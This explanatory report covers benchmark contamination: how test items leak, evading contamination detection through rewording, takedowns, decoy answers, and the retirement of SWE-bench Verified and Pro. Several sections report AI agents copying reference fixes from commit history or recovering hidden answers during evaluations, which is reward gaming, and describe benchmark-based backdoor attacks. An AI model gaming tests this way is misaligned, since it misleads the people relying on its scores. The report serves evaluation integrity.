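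The closest AI case with a seller is a theft from the French company Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that a group stole 450 code repositories, offered them for about $25,000, and threatened to release them free if nobody bought them. The files included benchmarking code, but not necessarily test answers. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that similar code was on sale again four months later.

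Owners can show people what a test is like without exposing live questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, publishes sample questions that its creators wrote but never used for scoring. These samples may satisfy a curious reader, but probably not a protester who thinks the live questions are flawed.

### What rewording does

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that reworded test items can get past filters and still raise scores. They trained Llama 2 models on reworded questions that an n-gram search did not flag. The 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent, about level with GPT-4 at the time, but this took 16 passes through the questions.

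The same team used a language model to search public training data for reworded benchmark items. They found overlaps with 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval in large pre-training sets, and with 12.8 percent in a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. Reworded copies can therefore appear without any intent to cheat, as they did when GPQA questions got into Soofi S.

In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) considered developers who cheat on purpose. They distinguished four types of developer: those who actively clean their data, those who are honest but negligent, those who train on tests without hiding it, and those who train on tests and try to hide it. They thought most developers were probably honest but negligent. To see what hiding achieves, they trained models on half of each of four benchmarks, using either the original questions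 or reworded ones.

| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, leaked half | Accuracy, other half | Leaked items caught by the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test items | 55.1% | 53.8% | – |
| Original items, five times | 92.7% | 63.3% | 40% |
| Reworded items, five times | 64.0% | 58.4% | 7% |

The detectors were set to raise false alarms on 5 percent of clean items, so random guessing would have caught 5 percent of leaked ones. Rewording hid the leak almost completely but also reduced the gain on the leaked half from 38 points to 9.

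In January 2026, Chai and colleagues found almost no such loss from rewording. Their contaminated Mistral-7B scored 97.1 percent on TruthfulQA when the training and test questions shared only their meaning, about the same as when the wording was identical. The uncontaminated version scored 25 percent. The two teams trained their models differently, so a reworded leak may raise a score by anything from a few points to nearly as much as an exact copy would.

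The newest evidence on exact copies comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), in which researchers let four open base models keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96 percent of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9 percent. In one run, the ERNIE model continued through the test in order and reproduced a typo from the original.

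The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and averaged the scores over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. As with Anthropic's corrections, this method can make a score too low. For example, it leaves ERNIE with under 4 percent on HumanEval.

ERNIE's recitations are strong evidence that test items were in its training data, but they don't show that anyone at Baidu put them there deliberately, since crawling a mirror could have had the same result. The check counts only exact copies, so it would miss items that a developer had reworded to hide them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions press reports alleging that some developers train on tests on purpose, but these allegations are much weaker evidence than a recited test.

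### False answers from the leaker

Suppose a leaker posts the bakery question with the wrong answer, 415. An agent that copies it loses a point it might have earned by counting. In the formula *c* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀), *a*₁ is then smaller than *a*₀, so the leak lowers the score. A rival could use this to lower the scores of agents that search well, though that remains hypothetical.

The owner can't easily correct the false answer, because if they announce that 415 is wrong, people will know which answers to distrust. A copyright complaint also suggests that the questions are genuine.

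In experiments, Wu and colleagues showed that supplied test or training data can both raise a model's benchmark score and plant harmful behaviour in it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep test sets from unknown sources out of their training data, even if they care little about fair scores.

### Copies that keep coming back

The PARCC leak shows that an owner's attempt to remove material can lead people who want it public to republish it. PARCC Inc., the nonprofit behind the exam, wrote to Oyler on 12 May, five days after her post, and she took the questions out. Ravitch (2016), in *An Expose of the PARCC Test*, also removed the material when asked. But Gadfly on the Wall Blog's *The PARCC Test* (2016) republished the whole article "as an act of civil disobedience", and the blog NYC Public School Parents (2016) thanked the many people who had done the same.

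By 24 May, NYC Public School Parents believed its post was one of the few still online that contained the questions, and expected it to be taken down within a day. Persistent takedowns seem to have removed most copies in about two weeks, although this is one blogger's impression.

If copies reappear at rate *r* and each stays up for average time *T*, the average number live at once is *rT*. If two new copies appear each week and each lasts three weeks, six are live on average. Cutting *T* to three days lowers the average to 0.86. If copies reappear randomly and independently, the number live at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of time with no copy live is e^(−*rT*).

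The last column below assumes, as before, that an agent has a 5 percent chance of finding any given live copy.

| New copies per week | Average time online | Average number live | Time with none live | Chance that an agent finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 weeks | 6 | 0.2% | 26% |
| 2 | 3 days | 0.86 | 42% | 4% |
| 2 | 4.3 hours | 0.05 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 3 days | 6 | 0.2% | 26% |

Faster removal helps a great deal, but keeping the web clear 95 percent of the time would require removing each copy within about four hours on average. GitHub gives users about one business day to remove individual files, so its complaints procedure is far too slow for an owner to meet that target.

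The last row of the table shows what happens if takedowns prompt people to repost. If *r* rises from two copies a week to 14, the number of live copies returns to six despite the faster removals. An owner therefore has to consider whether a complaint will shorten *T* by more than it raises *r*. A quiet request to the host may be better than a public threat.

### Copyright and contracts

Copyright law favours the owner when somebody publishes a whole secret test. Schmidt argued that printing the exams was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism. Posner accepted that a critic needs to quote some questions, but ruled that Schmidt had copied more than was reasonably necessary. Someone who quotes three questions to show they are flawed has a stronger defence than someone who posts the whole answer file.

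The victory did little to repair the damage. The ruling came nearly five years after Schmidt published the exams, and the court awarded the school board $500 of the $1.4 million it had sought in damages. Posner also found the order against further publication too vague to meet the legal standard.

Takedown notices work faster than lawsuits, but they can cover too much, as they did after the Claude Code leak. According to Bangor Daily News' *Common Core testing group wages aggressive campaign against critics on social media* (2016), PARCC Inc. asked for the removal of at least 10 blog posts and 33 tweets, including some that contained no test questions. These overly broad requests gave PARCC's critics a second grievance.

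Rewording test items weakens the owner's copyright claim, and some owners may have little claim to begin with. Jenkins points out that the US Copyright Office refuses protection where an AI system, not a person, determined the traditional elements of authorship. A team that generated its test items with a language model may therefore be unable to use copyright to stop people from copying them.

Contracts can restrict uses that copyright doesn't. *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, makes users agree to conditions before they download it. If they use a language model to grade answers, they must run the model themselves or use a service that guarantees not to train on the inputs. The software also keeps the solutions encrypted on disk, and the team holds back a private set of questions. These measures mainly prevent accidental leaks, since a determined user who can run the test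 can probably read the decrypted answers.

A contract binds only the people who signed it, and to enforce it the owner has to know which of them leaked. HuffPost reported that PARCC Inc. cited confidentiality agreements and demanded the teacher's name, but Oyler refused to give it. She later said she had received the post anonymously and didn't know who the teacher was. A benchmark owner could give each contributor a slightly different version of the questions, so that a leaked copy would reveal its source. But rewording would remove those differences, and identifying the leaker doesn't make the questions secret again. The Chicago district fired Schmidt for publishing its exams, but it still had to write new questions.

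### Faster detection

Owners can shorten *T* by finding copies sooner. They could run an automatic search every hour for distinctive phrases from the test, though each query reveals part of the test to the search company. The search would find exact copies but miss most reworded ones, so the copies that stayed up longest would tend to be the hardest to recognise.

Monitoring can also anger the people an owner depends on. EdWeek Market Brief's *Pearson, PARCC Criticized for Monitoring Social Media for Test Security* describes the backlash when test owners searched social media for leaked exam questions, and predicts that more parents would ask about the practice. Benchmark owners would be monitoring researchers and developers, which is less sensitive than monitoring children. Searching only public pages for text from the test would avoid most objections.

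### Decoy answers

An owner who can't remove the true answers could try to hide them among false ones, which might fool some agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security experiment in which researchers planted false secrets for ARTEX, an AI hacking agent. ARTEX reported a planted value as genuine in 30 of 110 runs, sometimes in the same report where it identified another item as a decoy. In seven other runs, it recorded a planted value but expressed doubt about it.

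Decoys have to be plausible to work. In a small informal check, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) found that storage folders with obviously fake contents attracted much less attention than believable ones. But a wrong answer believable enough to fool an agent can also mislead a student who finds the page, and decoys for a benchmark of medical exam questions would be false medical advice.

False answers that a benchmark's owner plants can also get into training data and stay there after the benchmark is forgotten. Developers would then train models on these errors, with no practical way to find them. Almost all of the harm would be to people who had nothing to do with the leak.

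Decoys wouldn't make the scores fair either. Suppose an agent gets 60 percent of the items right unaided and 95 percent when it finds the true answers. If it copies the first answer it finds, and a share *d* of the posted answers are false, it scores 0.95 × (1 − *d*), which equals its unaided score when *d* is about 0.37. For an agent that would get 30 percent unaided, *d* would have to be about 0.68, so no single proportion of decoys would correct both scores.

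A less harmful option is to add a few invented questions with correct answers to the private answer file before any leak. Like a canary string, they would reveal a leak but not reverse it, and nobody would learn anything false from them.

### How far a deliberate leak can be withdrawn

Withdrawal at the source is often possible, as Oyler's and Ravitch's edits show, but it achieves less when the leaker can repost the data on a new host. Each repost creates another source that the owner has to get taken down, even after winning every earlier dispute.

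Takedowns alone can keep the answers out of agents' reach only part of the time, about 42 percent of it in the three-day example. An evaluator can do better by disconnecting the test machine or using a fixed collection of pages, since neither depends on the leaker's cooperation. A blocklist is less reliable here, because the leaker can read a published one and post the next copy somewhere else.

The effect on scores is the hardest to prevent, because a crawler needs to collect only one copy. Suppose a crawler visits each page about once every 13 weeks. If six copies are live on average, it would collect the leak about 24 times a year. Cutting *T* to three days reduces that to about 3.4 times, but if the visits are random, the chance of collecting it at least once in a year is still about 97 percent. Once a developer trains on such a crawl, unlearning is as unreliable as it is after an accidental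 leak.

However often the leaker reposts the test, though, the owner can still use it offline for models whose training data predate the first copy.

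## Deciding whether to keep, trim or retire the benchmark

After the earlier steps, the owner of the bakery benchmark knows roughly which items agents can still find and which models trained on them. The owner can keep the benchmark and publish a note about the leak, trim it by dropping the exposed items, or retire it. The choice depends on how many items leaked, whether the owner can identify them, whether the remaining items still test the same things, and what people use the score for.

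### What a leak can add and what trimming costs

An owner can calculate an upper limit on score inflation without running any agents. If a share *c* of the items leaked, and a model would get a fraction *a* of those items right unaided, the leak can add at most *c* × (1 − *a*) to its score.

Sonar Pro retrieved copies of 84 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If that many items leaked from a benchmark of 2,500, the leak could add at most 2.5 percentage points to the score of a model that would otherwise get 25 percent. If a quarter of the items leaked, it could add almost 19.

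Trimming removes this error but makes the score less precise. The standard error of a score on *n* items is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), which measures how much the score would vary across sets of similar items.

| Items dropped | Items left | Standard error at 25% | Most that a leak of these items could add | Clean score after trimming, if the dropped items were easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 0.87 points | – | 25.0% |
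| 84 | 2,416 | 0.88 points | 2.5 points | 24.5% |
| 625 | 1,875 | 1.00 points | 18.8 points | 20.0% |

Dropping 84 items hardly affects precision. Dropping a quarter of the benchmark raises the standard error by about 15 percent, which is still worthwhile because it removes a much larger possible error.

The last column shows a more serious problem, which arises when the dropped items are easier than the rest, perhaps because people mostly copy short, well-known questions. If the model would get 40 percent of the dropped items right without any leak, dropping a quarter of the benchmark lowers the clean score from 25 to 20 percent, although the model hasn't changed. To find out whether the remaining items are representative, the owner can compare them with the dropped ones using models that predate the leak, and check that both groups cover the same subjects.

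If the remainder is harder, the owner can still compare models fairly by recalculating every old score on the trimmed set. This requires a record of which items each model got right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* provides one for that benchmark, with 67,000 results from 134 test-takers on 500 items. The lab also fits a Rasch model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer as

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − *z*)))

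where θ is the test-taker's ability and *z* is the item's difficulty. A model with a θ of 0 solves half the items with a *z* of 0 but only 27 percent of those with a *z* of 1. Trimming easy items would lower its raw score, but the estimate of θ should stay about the same. The owner should estimate the difficulties from models that never saw the leak, because memorised answers make an item look easier than it is.

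Trimming also requires a reliable list of the exposed items. Suppose the owner's check finds 80 percent of them. If 84 items leaked, about 17 leaked items remain, or 0.7 percent of the trimmed benchmark. If a quarter of the benchmark leaked, 125 leaked items remain among 2,000, which is over 6 percent. If the whole answer file leaked, there are no clean items to keep.

An owner who planned ahead can replace the lost items. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) recommends holding back part of the collected data as a reserve with the same make-up as the original dataset. The advice was for datasets whose source pages disappear, but reserve items would work as well after a leak if they have not leaked too.

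### Matching the decision to the use

A leak that makes a benchmark useless for one purpose may not matter for another.

| What people use the score for | Reasonable choice after a leak |
|---|---|
| Judging roughly what a model can do | Keep the benchmark if the possible inflation is small, and publish the estimate |
| Ranking the leading models | Trim it if the exposed items are known; otherwise retire it |
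| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | Stop relying on it alone, and add a test on fresh items |
| Checking whether an update has broken a model | Keep it, with the same items and set-up |

For safety decisions, it matters whether an error raises or lowers the score. A leak that inflates a score on a dangerous skill makes the developer more cautious than necessary, while a faulty test that rejects correct solutions makes the model look less capable than it is and the developer less cautious than it should be. OpenAI uses coding results in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing risks from its strongest models, and it found both problems in SWE-bench Verified.

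### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI later had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was ending its use of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

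The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

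The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. The 59.4 percent fault rate among the audited tasks doesn't apply to the other 362, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were hard for o3.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. The tests for one of them required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software.

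To see how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. All three reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 gave the exact code of a fix after seeing a fragment of the task description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed, and quoted a comment in the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash Preview received only a task's identification number and supplied the content of the fix, including the line numbers.

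The models' ability to recite solutions is strong evidence that they were trained on them, though the solutions may have come from the software projects rather than from copies of the benchmark. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite. It reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but not by how much, so readers can't tell which models benefited most.

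Trimming would not have fixed the benchmark. A model that solved 80.9 percent of the original tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 97 percent on the remaining 418, leaving almost no room to measure progress. Many of the solutions to those 418 tasks would also still be in training data. The loss of precision would have been small, with the standard error at a score of 80 percent rising from 1.8 to 2.0 points.

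The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility of a strategic motive, because declaring a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores, especially those of open models. However, OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and had helped to build the benchmark it was discrediting. Outsiders still can't fully check its conclusion. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task and calls for leaderboards to report a second score on any cleaner subset. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate that score from its audit without repeating the work.

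### How SWE-bench Pro fared

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects:

- 731 public tasks, from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code
- 276 private tasks, from the unpublished code of 18 startups
- 858 held-out tasks, from other open-source projects, which the company keeps for its own analysis

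Scale Labs expected the licences to discourage AI companies from training on the public projects. But the solutions are still online, so the deterrent depends on developers checking licences before they train. In its February probes, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Other organisations also switched from Verified to Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that it would track the new benchmark on its public dashboard.

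OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). The main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that incomplete solutions could pass.

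These figures imply that models passed some tasks they shouldn't have been able to pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4 percent of the tasks, which leaves 24.7 percent with other faults. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed some of them by guessing the missing requirements, remembering the solutions or finding them during the test.

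Some of the rise in scores since the benchmark's release may also reflect changes in how people ran the test. GPT-5 scored about 23 percent in Scale Labs' first results, but Scale Labs later listed it at 41.8 percent with high reasoning effort. Scale Labs ran some models with a limit of 50 steps and a cap on cost, and others with 250 steps and no cap. Launch scores are therefore a poor baseline for scores produced under looser limits.

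Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped its subset of SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Replacing the subset with DeepSWE raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on Artificial Analysis's overall index and moved it past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

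DeepSWE lasted about four months. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, FrontierCode 1.1, a test from the AI company Cognition, replaced it in October, and FrontierCode 2.0 followed in November. The index therefore used four different tests in this slot within seven months, so its May and November scores are hard to compare.

The successor to SWE-bench Verified failed largely because its tasks were faulty, which keeping them secret would not have fixed. An owner who retires one benchmark should therefore audit the next before recommending it. In July, OpenAI named no replacement and asked for new tests written by experienced developers specifically for evaluation.

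### Why people keep using retired datasets

A retirement notice won't stop people who never see it from using the benchmark. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) uses the term "zombie datasets" for datasets that keep circulating and feeding models after they are withdrawn. Their data can also remain in other datasets built from them.

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) examined six well-known cases in which a dataset was withdrawn or partly removed. In three of them, the dataset's website gave no explanation. Only the creators of Tiny Images told people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, and less than two months later someone uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. Published papers have since used its data hundreds of times.

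Luccioni and colleagues believe that most people who use deprecated datasets do so in good faith, because deprecation notices are scattered across news articles, papers and personal websites. They describe a case that closely resembles a leaked benchmark. Up to 10 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image benchmarks, had duplicates in the training images. Other researchers replaced the duplicates and published the result as ciFAIR, but people kept using the originals.

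Researchers keep using old datasets partly out of habit. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, observe that researchers usually choose the datasets that earlier papers used. One popular dataset about German bank customers had mislabelled categories in its documentation. A researcher published a corrected version in 2019, but the 1994 original remained in wide use. Benchmarks are especially hard to abandon because researchers who switch to a new one can no longer compare their results with earlier ones.

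### What a retirement notice should contain

Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report with six parts. They had mainly harmful datasets in mind, but each part has a counterpart for a leaked test.

| Part of the report | Possible content for a leaked benchmark |
|---|---|
| Reasons | When the items leaked, how the owner knows, and which models show signs of having seen them |
| Execution plan | What will happen to the files and the leaderboard, and which other benchmarks include the same items |
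| Appeals | Whom to contact with evidence that the decision was wrong |
| Timeline | The date after which new scores no longer count as evidence of what current models can do |
| Later access | Who may still use the data, and for what |
| Publication check | A statement that conferences can ask authors to sign, confirming that they do not rely on retired data |

A benchmark owner should also list the exposed and faulty items by ID. If the owner recommends a successor in the notice, they should explain how they checked it. In its notice, OpenAI gives detailed reasons and asks other developers to stop reporting scores, but it doesn't identify every faulty task, and the successor it recommended turned out to have similar faults.

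Longjohn and colleagues recommend displaying the notice where people used to download the dataset, at a permanent address. The site Papers with Code did this for Tiny Images with a warning at the top of the dataset's page. Owners of a leaked benchmark could also post the notice on the leaderboard and the code repository, since many users will never visit the project's website. If they gated the dataset, they can also write to everyone who downloaded it.

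### Running a retired test

A retired benchmark can still be useful for regression checks, which look for abilities that a model has lost after an update. Suppose that on a 500-task benchmark, a new version of a model fails 20 tasks that the old version solved and solves 8 that the old version failed. Its score drops by 2.4 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

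But both versions were tested on the same items, so only the 28 results that changed matter for the comparison. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen less than 4 percent of the time. The developer should run the test again to confirm the drop, and then look for its cause. A steady score would be weaker evidence that ability has held up, because a model may still answer memorised items correctly after its general ability has declined.

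Old tests can also show trends. Many earlier models have a score on SWE-bench Verified but not on its successors, and some are no longer available to retest. Epoch AI was still updating its version of the test on 6 March 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It runs the tasks without network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix, so agents can't look up the solutions.

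Leaked evaluation data is safest to use for comparing older models with each other. Newer models may have trained on more copies of the solutions, so rising scores could reflect greater exposure as well as better programming. Anyone who publishes a trend line should mark when the scores became unreliable.

Developers often continue to report such scores with a caveat. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to the SWE-bench Pro result in its GPT-5.5 launch announcement, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Such footnotes are better than nothing, but sales presentations that quote the scores rarely include them.

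### Choosing a replacement

An owner who retires a leaked benchmark can protect the next one in several ways, which work best in combination.

| Protection | What it mainly prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Copying by crawlers and the public | The answers may exist elsewhere, and items may leak when people run the test | Outsiders can't inspect the test |
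| Gated access | Automated and anonymous downloads | A user can upload an ungated copy | Registration deters some users |
| Encrypted files | Plain text in crawls and search results | Anyone with the key can publish the contents | Users have to decrypt the files |
| Renewed items | Damage from older leaks | New items leak in turn | Continual work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |

**Private items.** *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) published 24 of its 100 programming tasks and kept 76 private. The public tasks let outsiders judge the quality of the test. If the public tasks leak into training data, models should start to do better on them than on the private ones, but with so few tasks only a large leak would be visible. If each task were graded pass or fail, the gap at a score of 50 percent would have to exceed about 23 percentage points to rule out chance at the usual 95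 percent level. The benchmark awards partial credit, which should reduce this figure somewhat.

A gap between public and private scores also doesn't prove contamination. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.1 percent on the public tasks and 14.9 percent on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 and 17.8 percent. Scale Labs takes this as evidence that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of ability. However, the private tasks use startups' code, which may be harder to work with, and the gap for Claude is small enough to be due to chance.

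The solutions to a benchmark's tasks may be public even when the tasks are private. Cognition hasn't released the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, but they come from open-source projects where the original changes are public. Artificial Analysis lets agents use the internet during this test but scores a task zero if the agent looked up the original solution. A rule-based scanner checks each log, and a language model reviews less clear cases, such as downloads from a mirror of the project.

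Keeping a benchmark private also makes it hard to verify a developer's results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5 percent for its predecessor. Ganhotra points out that the company gave no scores for other developers' models and didn't explain how it built or checked the test. He argues that private benchmarks need the same published audits as public ones.

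*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* notes that requiring registration for access adds accountability, and gives the example of ImageNet, an image collection that requires users to sign in. But registration alone isn't enough, since Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were re-uploaded anyway. Keeping data private on a hosting site can fail too. In July 2026, models under test reached non-public benchmark material at Hugging Face.

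**Encrypted files.** OpenAI now advises owners to put a password on any benchmark data they post. The owner can publish the password beside the file, since the main purpose is to keep readable text out of crawls. This protects better against accidental training than against agents. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recovered BrowseComp's answers.

Regularly replacing a benchmark's items limits how long any leak can affect new scores. Longjohn and colleagues recommend such "living" datasets but acknowledge that results from different dates may not be directly comparable. Owners can reduce this problem by running the same models on the old and new versions, as Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) does.

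| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 points |

The six models scored within 7.6 points of each other on the old version and are spread over 21.6 points on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Models that had trained on the old tasks, or on very similar ones, would probably lose more points, but so would models that struggle with larger tasks. The reference solutions in the new version change 89 percent more lines of code on average, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Cognition would need new tasks as difficult as the old ones to do that.

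### Whether secret tests last longer

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used 60 text benchmarks to test whether private tests stay useful for longer than public ones. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models' scores are near the highest level the test seems to allow.

To measure this, they take the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ and divide it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is

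*S* = e^(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

The team found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Age and number of items predicted saturation most consistently, and older benchmarks and those with fewer items were more saturated. Age had a modest effect. About 43 percent of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55 percent of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

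The finding about privacy rests on only four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. The study gives no evidence that secrecy extends a benchmark's life, but with so few benchmarks it can't rule out a large effect.

The overall saturation rate also depends on how the study counts test items. It uses the square root of the number of items when it calculates the standard error, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A benchmark with 2,500 items then counts as if it had 50. If the best model scores 50 percent on it and the fifth-best 45 percent, the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 2,500 items, the index would be almost zero, because a 5-point gap on a test of that size is very unlikely to be chance. When the team recalculated the index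 with the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18 percent remained in the same category.

Secrecy is worthwhile even if private benchmarks saturate as quickly as public ones, because it protects scores from contamination. If every leading model can solve the bakery question by counting, the question no longer separates them, however well the owner has guarded the answer. But their scores on it are genuine, which nobody could assume if the answer, 405, were all over the web.

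The owner of a private benchmark therefore has to plan to replace it too. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark while designing it. The owner might commit to replacing items once the top five scores differ by less than the margin of error, or once a known leak could raise a model's score by more than the gap between the two best models.
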